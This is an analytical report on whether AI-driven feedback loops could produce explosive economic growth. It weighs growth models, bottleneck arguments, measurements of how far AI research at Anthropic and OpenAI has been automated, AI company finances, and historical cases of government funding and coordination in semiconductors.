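Erdil and Besiroglu think the record supports the theory. The theory implies that growth should speed up while food supply limits population, should stop speeding up once population growth slows, and should not stay far above the fastest rates of population growth, about 3% a year. All of this roughly happened. But economists knew these facts when they developed the models, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

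### How AI could restore the link

Davidson imagines that a company announces robots that can do any human job more cheaply. Total labour would then consist of people and robots, and extra output could buy more robots. The old loop would operate again, with robots in place of children.

Growth could become very fast in this situation even if technology stopped improving. Erdil and Besiroglu work this out for an economy in which investment buys AI workers and machines, and in which doubling both doubles output. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

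cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save. They estimated the cost of the computing hardware and electricity for one AI worker at about $15,000, from 2023 chip prices and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 calculations per second. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough. If the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to save everything. The result therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of ten, though falling chip prices make the condition easier to meet each year. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies.

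Growth in this model jumps to a high rate and then stays there. The feedback exponent B is zero before and after the jump. Economists often call growth above 30% a year "explosive", but an economy could reach that rate through one jump, without the continuing acceleration that a singularity requires.

Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economics of advanced AI and found that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could build copies of themselves, while automating research alone might not. The condition r + κ > 1 explains why. With r at 0.32, κ must exceed 0.68 to meet the condition, and automating production brings κ close to 1 without any new ideas.

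Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates that the AI software loop alone has about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress, compared with about 65% for a loop through better chip technology and 80% for one through making more chips. These figures are the judgements of people who have studied the models, not calculations from data. Their order makes sense because building another chip factory requires fewer new ideas than inventing a better chip.

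Feedback loops can also strengthen one another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled an economy in which progress in one research field helps others and higher output funds more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. They call the simulation simple, and it starts with software research already fully automated, which is the most disputed step.

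In these models, growth accelerates when people no longer have to supply the labour. But someone still decides how much output to save and how much to spend on research, and most of the models treat those choices as fixed numbers. So even if growth accelerated because human labour was no longer needed, that would not show that people had lost the ability to choose goals or to stop.

### Tasks that machines can't do

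The most important objection is that machines may not replace people in every task. In a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, production consists of many tasks, some of which firms automate. Growth can explode if AI automates every task in both production and research, but any essential tasks that remain hard to improve hold back everything else. Davidson notes that automating a fixed set of tasks in this model raises growth only temporarily, so sustaining a higher rate requires continued automation.

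The size of the bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, in this case between tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, have a simple formula for the gain when machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of total cost:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity, which must be below 1. When σ is 0.5, the formula works like an hour's commute with 20 minutes on a bus and 40 minutes of walking. An instantaneous bus would cut the journey to 40 minutes, so the commuter could make at most 1.5 times as many trips. In the same way, infinitely productive machines in a third of the economy would raise output by 50%. With σ at 0.3, the gain is a little under 20%, and with σ at 0.75, output more than triples. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, so infinite productivity there would add about 2% to output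 when σ is 0.5.

Erdil and Besiroglu used a similar model, also with σ at 0.5, and found that automating 90% of tasks increases output 100-fold. Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a tenfold increase. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure is higher because they also assume that all the workers and other resources move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, which then have ten times as many. With the same assumption, automating a third of the economy raises output by 125% instead of 50%. The true gain probably lies between the two estimates, since a displaced accountant can retrain as an electrician, but this takes time and the accountant may be less productive in the new job.

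Even a 100-fold increase is a one-time rise in the level of output. Spread over 18 years, it would mean growth of about 30% a year, and over 50 years, about 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed unlimited machine input for the automated tasks, but they estimated that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated human workers.

The two papers start from nearly the same r, about a third, but use different values for the elasticity σ. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that bottlenecks would block very large gains only if σ were below about a third. They considered this unlikely, because estimates for capital and labour in the United States run from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, but for substitution between tasks, not between capital and labour as a whole. The two sets of numbers are compatible because firms can respond to higher wages by automating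 more tasks, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

### How slowly bottlenecks could release growth

Jones and Tonetti then simulated an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. They based one version on American business since 1950 and the other on the computer industry, where machines have improved much faster. The results below come from the preliminary draft of their paper dated 29 March 2026.

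If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Their measure of feedback, which plays the same role as r + κ, is 0.95 in the historical version and 2.06 in the computer version. Growth is explosive when the measure is above 1. The historical version is so close to this threshold that small changes in the measure have a large effect on long-run growth. At 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19% a year, but only very slowly. At 0.90, their formula gives 9%, and above 1 there is no steady rate.

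To get the data behind these numbers, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to research which tasks industries had automated in each period. From its answers, they concluded that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers had. When they halved the rate of automation ChatGPT reported, that minimum fell to 0.1 points. They call the measurement "heroic", and the forecasts can't be more reliable than the measurement.

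Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that automation will come much sooner than even the fast scenario allows, and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post gives the fast scenario's growth in 2040 as 13%, so the paper's figures seem to have changed between versions. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks.

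Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of bottlenecks have gone. Computers invert matrices quickly, for example, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough. These positions are compatible because in both the outcome depends on the speed of automation, though they differ about what speed to expect.

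Bottlenecks can also arise inside AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability* distinguishes between making AI researchers cheaper to run and making them more capable. Lower running costs increase the number of AI researchers, much like population growth. If AI becomes more capable but no cheaper, the number of AI researchers is fixed, and growth fades as it does with a fixed number of people. Computing power may be another bottleneck, since *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found in one of its two models that extra research labour could hardly replace computing power.

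### Physical limits and delays

Land, energy and materials are harder to multiply than machines. Growth can still accelerate if r + κ > 1. With r at 0.32, this requires fixed resources to account for less than about a third of production. But the condition assumes that their share stays constant. If nothing can easily replace a scarce resource, its price and its share of production rise as the economy grows, and acceleration ends.

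Roodman ran a simulation that included natural resources, which sunlight slowly renews and economic activity uses up. Plentiful resources at first brought the economic explosion forward by a thousand years, but the growing economy then exhausted them and output collapsed. He warns against taking this literally, because people in the model never change their behaviour, whereas real societies can switch to cleaner energy or recycle water.

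Delays are less of an obstacle, since they rule out infinite output but not very fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu found that a lag of a few years in building AI workers only slightly reduced the growth rate in their model. They also think regulation is unlikely to hold back explosive growth for decades, because the gains from allowing AI would be so large. England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers for decades from the 1780s, but smugglers carried both abroad. That ban was meant to keep a technology from foreigners, so it is weak evidence about whether a government could restrict a technology's use at home.

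### Growth rates, probabilities and what they depend on

The published forecasts range from almost no change to a singularity within a few years.

| Source | Forecast | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, historical version | Growth of 2.5% in 2075 | Automation continues as it has since 1950 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer version | Growth of 9.6% in 2040 | All machines improve like computers |
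| Davidson | More than a 10% chance of 30% growth by 2100 | More than a 30% chance of sufficiently advanced AI, then more than a one-in-three chance that growth follows |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About even odds of 30% growth by 2100 | Both widespread automation and the growth that follows from it |
| Davidson and colleagues | A singularity within six years | Software research is fully automated, with 5% automation elsewhere |

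In an appendix to the same report, Davidson puts his own probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, so the 10% is best read as a minimum. The economists in a survey he cites expected income per person to grow by about 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and had no questions about advanced AI.

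Almost nobody in this debate disputes that growth would become very fast if machines could do everything. The forecasts differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much machines will do and how soon. The idea equation can't supply those numbers. It shows only that growth accelerates if the returns are high enough, just as the compound interest formula shows how fast savings grow at 5% but not whether any bank pays that rate.

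Past growth data are of limited help because they all come from an economy that needed human workers. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that predicting explosive growth means using models well outside the conditions under which they have been tested. The same is true of predicting that bottlenecks will hold it back. In Jones and Tonetti's historical version, full automation, permanent bottlenecks and the case in between produce growth paths that nobody could tell apart for the next 75 years, although one ends in an explosion and another in growth close to 0.5% a year.

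Measurements from inside AI research could narrow the range sooner than economy-wide data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two of the most important as future work: estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when economic feedback is included, and measuring the returns to research while growth is changing, which existing theory handles less easily than steady growth.

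## Measurements of AI feeding back into AI research and investment

AI research offers the most direct test of the techno-capital loop. The same few companies build the models, use them for research and sell them to pay for the next ones, and each cycle takes months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of the AI testing organisation METR and eight co-authors, calculates the strength of such a loop by multiplying the strengths of its links. For example, if a 10% better model speeds up research by 5%, and 5% faster research makes the next model 2% better, the loop has a strength of 0.2. The loop accelerates by itself only if its strength is above 1, so a high figure for one link is weak evidence of acceleration without measurements of the others.

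### Trends in what the models can do

If the loop were accelerating, models should be improving at a rising rate. Epoch AI combines 37 tests of AI systems into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch believes a faster trend began in early 2024. Progress since then has been steady. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, for OpenAI's GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra. This is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch had measured since 2024.

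The rate of improvement therefore rose once and then stayed roughly level, much as it did in Nordhaus's computing data. Feedback probably didn't cause the rise. The coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025, about a year after the trend changed, and AI could do little research before such agents existed.

Ordinary growth in inputs is large enough to explain the steady part. Estimates in Cunningham's paper imply that the index gains about 4.5 points each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute would grow 12- to 15-fold a year and add 16 to 18 points to the index. The match is rough, and the 4.5-point estimate comes from many of the same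 models, but the calculation leaves no steady growth that has to be explained by AI's help with research.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists the best horizons as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The horizon grew by factors of 8, 10 and 9 in successive years, which is exponential growth with a doubling about every four months. METR had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period since 2019, so this trend too became faster and then held steady.

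In 2026 the measure became unreliable for the most capable models. Clark gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Other tests have become too easy as well. Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2026), found that models now master tests in months that were meant to challenge them for years. It therefore became much harder for researchers to detect an acceleration just as AI began to do a larger share of the research.

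A single strong model isn't enough to show an acceleration. Todd cautions that a good result on long, multi-step tasks may come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company can't repeat. A real acceleration could also be hidden for a while, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's share of the work. Before Claude Code was released, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic added to its software. In May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. By September the share had passed 90%, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, an article on the company's filing for its stock-market listing.

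This share can't pass 100%, so it can't be used to measure much further acceleration. The amount of code has no such limit. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In the third quarter, the average per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. A few very heavy users may account for part of the difference, since they raise the average but not the typical figure. If progress were proportional to code, Anthropic's models should have been improving dozens of times as fast as in 2024, and capability trends show nothing close to that. Anthropic concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

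In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (close collaboration between AI and people) or above, and none was at AL5.

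凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Claude may overestimate or underestimate its own share of the work, and the July list may miss tasks that people did in February but no longer do. Such errors can't fully explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figure.

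Even a perfect measurement of AI's share of research work would not show how much faster research goes, because the remaining tasks limit the overall speed, as they do in the wider economy. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly, the work as a whole would go only about 35% faster. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

An October 2026 study of Anthropic's workforce also suggests that human attention limits the loop. The study, two of whose authors work at Anthropic, used internal data and 17 employee interviews, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. By August, agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting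 for human input. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. However, an agent that waits 80% of the time could do up to five times as much work if it needed no human input, so a modest gain in reliability might quickly lead to a large increase in output.

OpenAI has reported a similar change. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, about the cost of another employee. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net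 Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, noted that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

These companies choose what to publish, and outsiders have rarely been able to check it. METR (2026) did review the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and wrote that on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and recommended larger staff surveys with more finely graded answers. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, listed four conditions for models to build improved successors and said that none had yet been met, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*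 (2026).

### How much faster researchers work

At a July 2025 workshop described in *When AI Builds AI*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, some experts saw the growing use of AI in research as an early sign of full automation, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Which view is right depends largely on how much AI speeds up the work.

Most estimates are self-reported. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, respondents reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with access to Claude Mythos Preview.

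METR's 2025 trial is a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. The trial randomly assigned whether 16 experienced developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. With AI they took 19% longer, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because the tools were those of early 2025, but people probably haven't become much better at judging their own speed.

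METR's follow-up trial suggested a speed-up from AI, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld tasks they might have had to do unaided. The trial therefore missed much of the work AI helps with most, and probably underestimates the speed-up. In a safety report for one of its models, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress because of AI.

Measuring finished products avoids the problem of self-reports. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan (2026) reported their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Before a program is released, people still have to decide what to build, then review and fix the code, and users download the program only if they want it. Turning more code into a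 better AI model requires the same steps.

METR has also tested agents on AI research using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, though it stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would represent nearly three years of full-time work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record, and they made only small contributions.

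Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer an explanation in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, comparing an agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot quickly takes all the fruit within its reach, and running it for longer yields little more. The next model can reach higher, so gains come in steps with each release. If this is right, a company can't speed up research indefinitely by running more copies of the same model, and a test that starts from a highly optimised record will make AI look weaker than one that starts from a neglected problem.

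Cunningham notes that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but fail most complex debugging tasks. The paper also cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, in which Mythos Preview made a better choice than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

Open-ended research has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that the difficulty has moved from writing the code to choosing what to test and judging whether the answer is good.

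### Estimating the strength of the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines the links into one number. The familiar condition that the returns to research, r, must exceed 1 applies when AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, the condition becomes

r × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The Epoch index gains 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold, or 4.5 points per doubling. The paper calculates r by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. At that value, an acceleration that needs no further growth in staff or chips can start only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

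The actual gain seems to be smaller than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code. If engineers got no benefit from AI then and are four times as productive now, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would be more than nine times as productive.

Even the 9% is too high, because research needs more than engineers' work. One Epoch estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that is right, a fourfold gain in people's productivity raises total research effort by only about 3% per point.

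A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% a point, its strength is about 0.56, so a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually brings another 0.56%, which brings another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. At 3% a point, the total is only about 1.2%. Both estimates therefore imply some feedback, which adds roughly 20% to 130% to the original improvement, but it needs new money, chips and people to keep going.

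The conclusion depends heavily on r. The next table shows the threshold recalculated for several published estimates of algorithmic progress, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research (r) | Gain per index point needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
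| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (all improvements, including after initial training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a 9% gain would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would push r down again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Forethought's researchers have used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, which include both a rapid slowdown and a very fast acceleration.

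The paper also includes figures for a check that doesn't rely on surveys. Older estimates imply that one extra index point has about the same effect as running 15% to 35% more AI researchers at the old level of ability. How much this adds to total research depends on the share of the budget spent on running them. To reach the threshold, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI under the higher estimate, and even the entire budget wouldn't be enough under the lower one.

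No company publishes that share. OpenAI's 100-fold increase could have raised it from 0.1% of research computing to 10%, or from 0.01% to 1%. At that rate, it would soon reach the whole budget from either starting point, so this link will either become strong soon or stop strengthening.

The paper concludes that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger. That is a fair reading, though the survey behind the 9% is the weakest part of the calculation, and most of its errors would overstate the loop's strength. Forecasters were also cautious. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%.

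### Why the loop might strengthen and then stall

AI researchers need computers to run experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing on experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model. If a laboratory had ten times as many researchers but the same number of chips, many of the researchers would have to wait to run their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One of their economic models implied that researchers could replace computing power fairly easily. The other, which assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, implied that they hardly could. The data don't show which is right, because staff and computing power grew together. Cunningham and his co-authors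 suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Such a survey would be cheap, but it would again depend on people's own estimates.

Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be of any use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

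Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress did help large training runs much more than small ones, which would weaken the case for a loop that runs on software alone. Another explanation is that researchers knew they would soon have more compute, so they looked for algorithms that would exploit it. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different ones.

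Some gains can also happen only once. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can at most double its efficiency. The training steps that AI can't improve are bottlenecks too. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then slow down, which the paper calls a growth spurt. Anyone who measured the loop during the spurt would find it self-sustaining and wrongly expect the acceleration to continue.

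Acceleration in AI research might also have little effect elsewhere. Agents improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding, mathematics and speeding up software. The loop requires only those abilities, whereas the wider economy needs many others. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even while scores on standard tests have kept rising. If he is right, the tests exaggerate even the abilities that the loop needs. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have automated, and propose tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes on capital.

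Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no flattening in the trends so far. This is weak evidence, since an S-curve could look the same at this stage. Anthropic has better support for its statement in *When AI builds itself* that fully autonomous self-improvement hasn't arrived and is not inevitable.

### Whether AI pays for more AI

Software is half of the loop that e/acc describes. In the other half, revenue from better models must fund still better ones. Anthropic's preparations for its stock-market listing in November 2026 made this financial half unusually visible.

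Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. It reported a net loss of $104 billion over the same nine months, but much of this was an accounting effect. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and the recorded cost of those notes rose with the company's value.

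The cost of computing is a better guide to whether the loop pays for itself. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 was $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than in the same period of 2025, which implies a rise from about $4.4 billion to about $18.8 billion. Revenue grew roughly 13-fold, so computing costs fell from about 170% of revenue to about 57%.

This is strong evidence for the capital half of the loop, though some of that computing serves customers rather than research. What is left must also cover staff and other costs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss that quarter, on revenue of $17 billion.

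Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next, "continuously accelerating our pace of development", though it was selling shares when it made the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the claim as the core of Anthropic's business plan and adds that the company expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't close the loop. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026 while quarterly revenue grew 86-fold, so it earned far more per employee. But revenue per employee can rise because the product is popular, whether or not the product speeds up its own development.

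The planned expansion is much larger than current revenue can support. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The payments are due over many years, so the company doesn't need the money now, but it needs very rapid growth to continue. In the meantime, it has a reserve of money from investors. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. The listing brought in another $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, a German report for investors.

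Investment made in expectation of an acceleration is not evidence that one has begun, but it does make the loop depend on investors' confidence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, as doubts spread about debt-funded spending on AI.

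The gap is wider for the industry as a whole. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's third-quarter sales were about $68 billion at an annual rate, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the four big companies also have AI revenue and data centres last for years. Still, they pay for much of the construction with profits from advertising, shopping and older cloud services. This is consistent with a techno-capital loop, in which earlier technology funds new technology, but AI does not yet fund its own growth.

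Revenue growth also shows signs of slowing. Todd had expected this because he thought Anthropic's growth might fall back towards the industry's once it caught up with OpenAI. Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, tracks its customers' spending on AI. In October 2026 their spending on AI computing rose by only 0.5% for Anthropic and 2.1% for OpenAI, while prices fell by about 21% in six weeks. If prices fall by a fifth and spending barely changes, customers are buying roughly a quarter more, but the sellers have hardly any extra money for research. These figures cover only one month, Ramp's customers include many technology firms, and 1% of its customers account for 80% of the revenue.

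For the loop to run through the whole economy, AI also has to raise output outside the companies that sell it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. When asked, people say they would need to be paid far more to give up chatbots than the companies earn, but this benefit, like that of the free services Kurzweil cites, doesn't pay for more technology.

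## Where people funded, steered or stopped the process

Growth rates can't test e/acc's third proposition, that the techno-capital loop runs without human direction, because a growth curve looks the same whether or not anyone planned the growth. Case histories are more useful because they record who paid for a technology, who directed its development and whether anyone managed to stop it.

### A law that people have to fulfil

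In his manifesto, Andreessen defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", which he wants to ensure the fulfilment of the law of accelerating returns. Poe, in a hostile blog post titled *Marc Andreessen*, takes this to be the manifesto's central thesis. The law of gravity holds without human effort, but if technology needs people to propel it, they could also stop.

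The founders have the same difficulty in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They call accurate top-down control of the process practically impossible, yet they also want people to "help its acceleration rather than attempt to decelerate it". If people can help accelerate the process, they must have some influence over its speed.

Supporters can reasonably reply that people can take part in a process without controlling it. Engineers, investors and e/acc campaigners could all act deliberately without anyone choosing the result, as traders on a stock exchange do. The founders object only to planners who try to run a chaotic system with a simple model of it, and they expect many competing experiments to find uses that a planner would miss.

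This answer removes the contradiction, but it makes the claim much weaker than Land's "brake failure". The founders write that over-regulating technologies "slows down progress", so they accept that governments can slow the loop. They deny only that anyone can choose where it goes. This turns the law into a forecast that holds if governments don't interfere.

Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, a sympathetic response to Andreessen, distinguishes active from passive optimism. Andreessen's "deliberate propulsion" is clearly active, while the founders' "faith in the dynamical adaptation process" sounds closer to passive.

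In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicts that progress will become so fast that it will "literally get out of our control", ending the illusion that people have a hand "on the plug". But he writes that every point on his curves "represents an intense human drama of innovation and competition". These remarks are compatible if people have supplied all the effort so far but will later lose the ability to follow or stop the process. On this reading, the loss of control is a forecast that past curves cannot confirm.

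### Public buyers and shared targets behind Moore's law

Kurzweil illustrates his five paradigms of computing with the machines that counted the 1890 American census, a British wartime codebreaking machine, the computer CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, the transistor computers of the first space launches and his own personal computer. Governments were the customers for three of the five, and the Census Bureau had received the first computer of the model CBS used.

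Public money mattered most for the first integrated circuits. In 1971 the economist John Tilton compiled the circuits' average price and the share of American circuit output that went to the military.

| Year | Average price of an integrated circuit | Share of output for the military |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1964 | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1966 | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 37% |

Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the chip largely with their own money, but at $50 each, hardly any commercial customers wanted one. Government buyers such as the Minuteman missile programme paid for the production through which the companies learned to make chips cheaply, and by 1968 commercial customers bought most of the output. Commercial profits came to fund the loop only after the US government had been almost the only buyer of chips for several years. Nobody knows how much later the loop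 would have started without those purchases.

The American government stepped in again in 1987, after Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips. Fourteen American chip makers and the Defense Department set up a research consortium called SEMATECH. The government contributed about $100 million a year until 1996. SEMATECH later focused on improving the equipment that American suppliers sold to all its members.

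In 1996 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chip companies and estimated that membership cut companies' own research spending by about 9%, or $300 million a year in total. Members probably spent less because they shared results instead of repeating one another's work, but the lower spending doesn't show that SEMATECH made chips improve faster.

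The companies also had to agree on timing. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals and test equipment all at once, and a supplier that is ready two years early has nobody to sell to. In 1992 the industry's American trade association brought engineers together to write a national roadmap. It listed the smallest feature size and due year of each future generation, and the problems nobody yet knew how to solve. Companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in the late 1990s, and the roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

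The last edition appeared in 2016. By then chip makers had hardly raised clock speeds for a decade, because faster chips overheated, so smaller transistors no longer improved every product in the same way. Phone makers and data centre builders wanted different things from a chip. The number of companies making the most advanced logic chips had also fallen from nineteen in 2001 to four. With so few left, they could talk to their suppliers directly, and they had good reasons to hide their plans from one another.

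Researchers disagree about how much the targets caused the trend. Mollick thinks they helped to cause it, and the economist Kenneth Flamm gives coordination some credit for the faster fall in chip prices in the late 1990s. The roadmap's 1994 edition expected chips with 180-nanometre features in 2001, but companies were selling them in 1999. They may have hurried because each knew the official date and wanted to beat its rivals. But the engineers then moved later targets to earlier dates, so the trend also influenced the targets.

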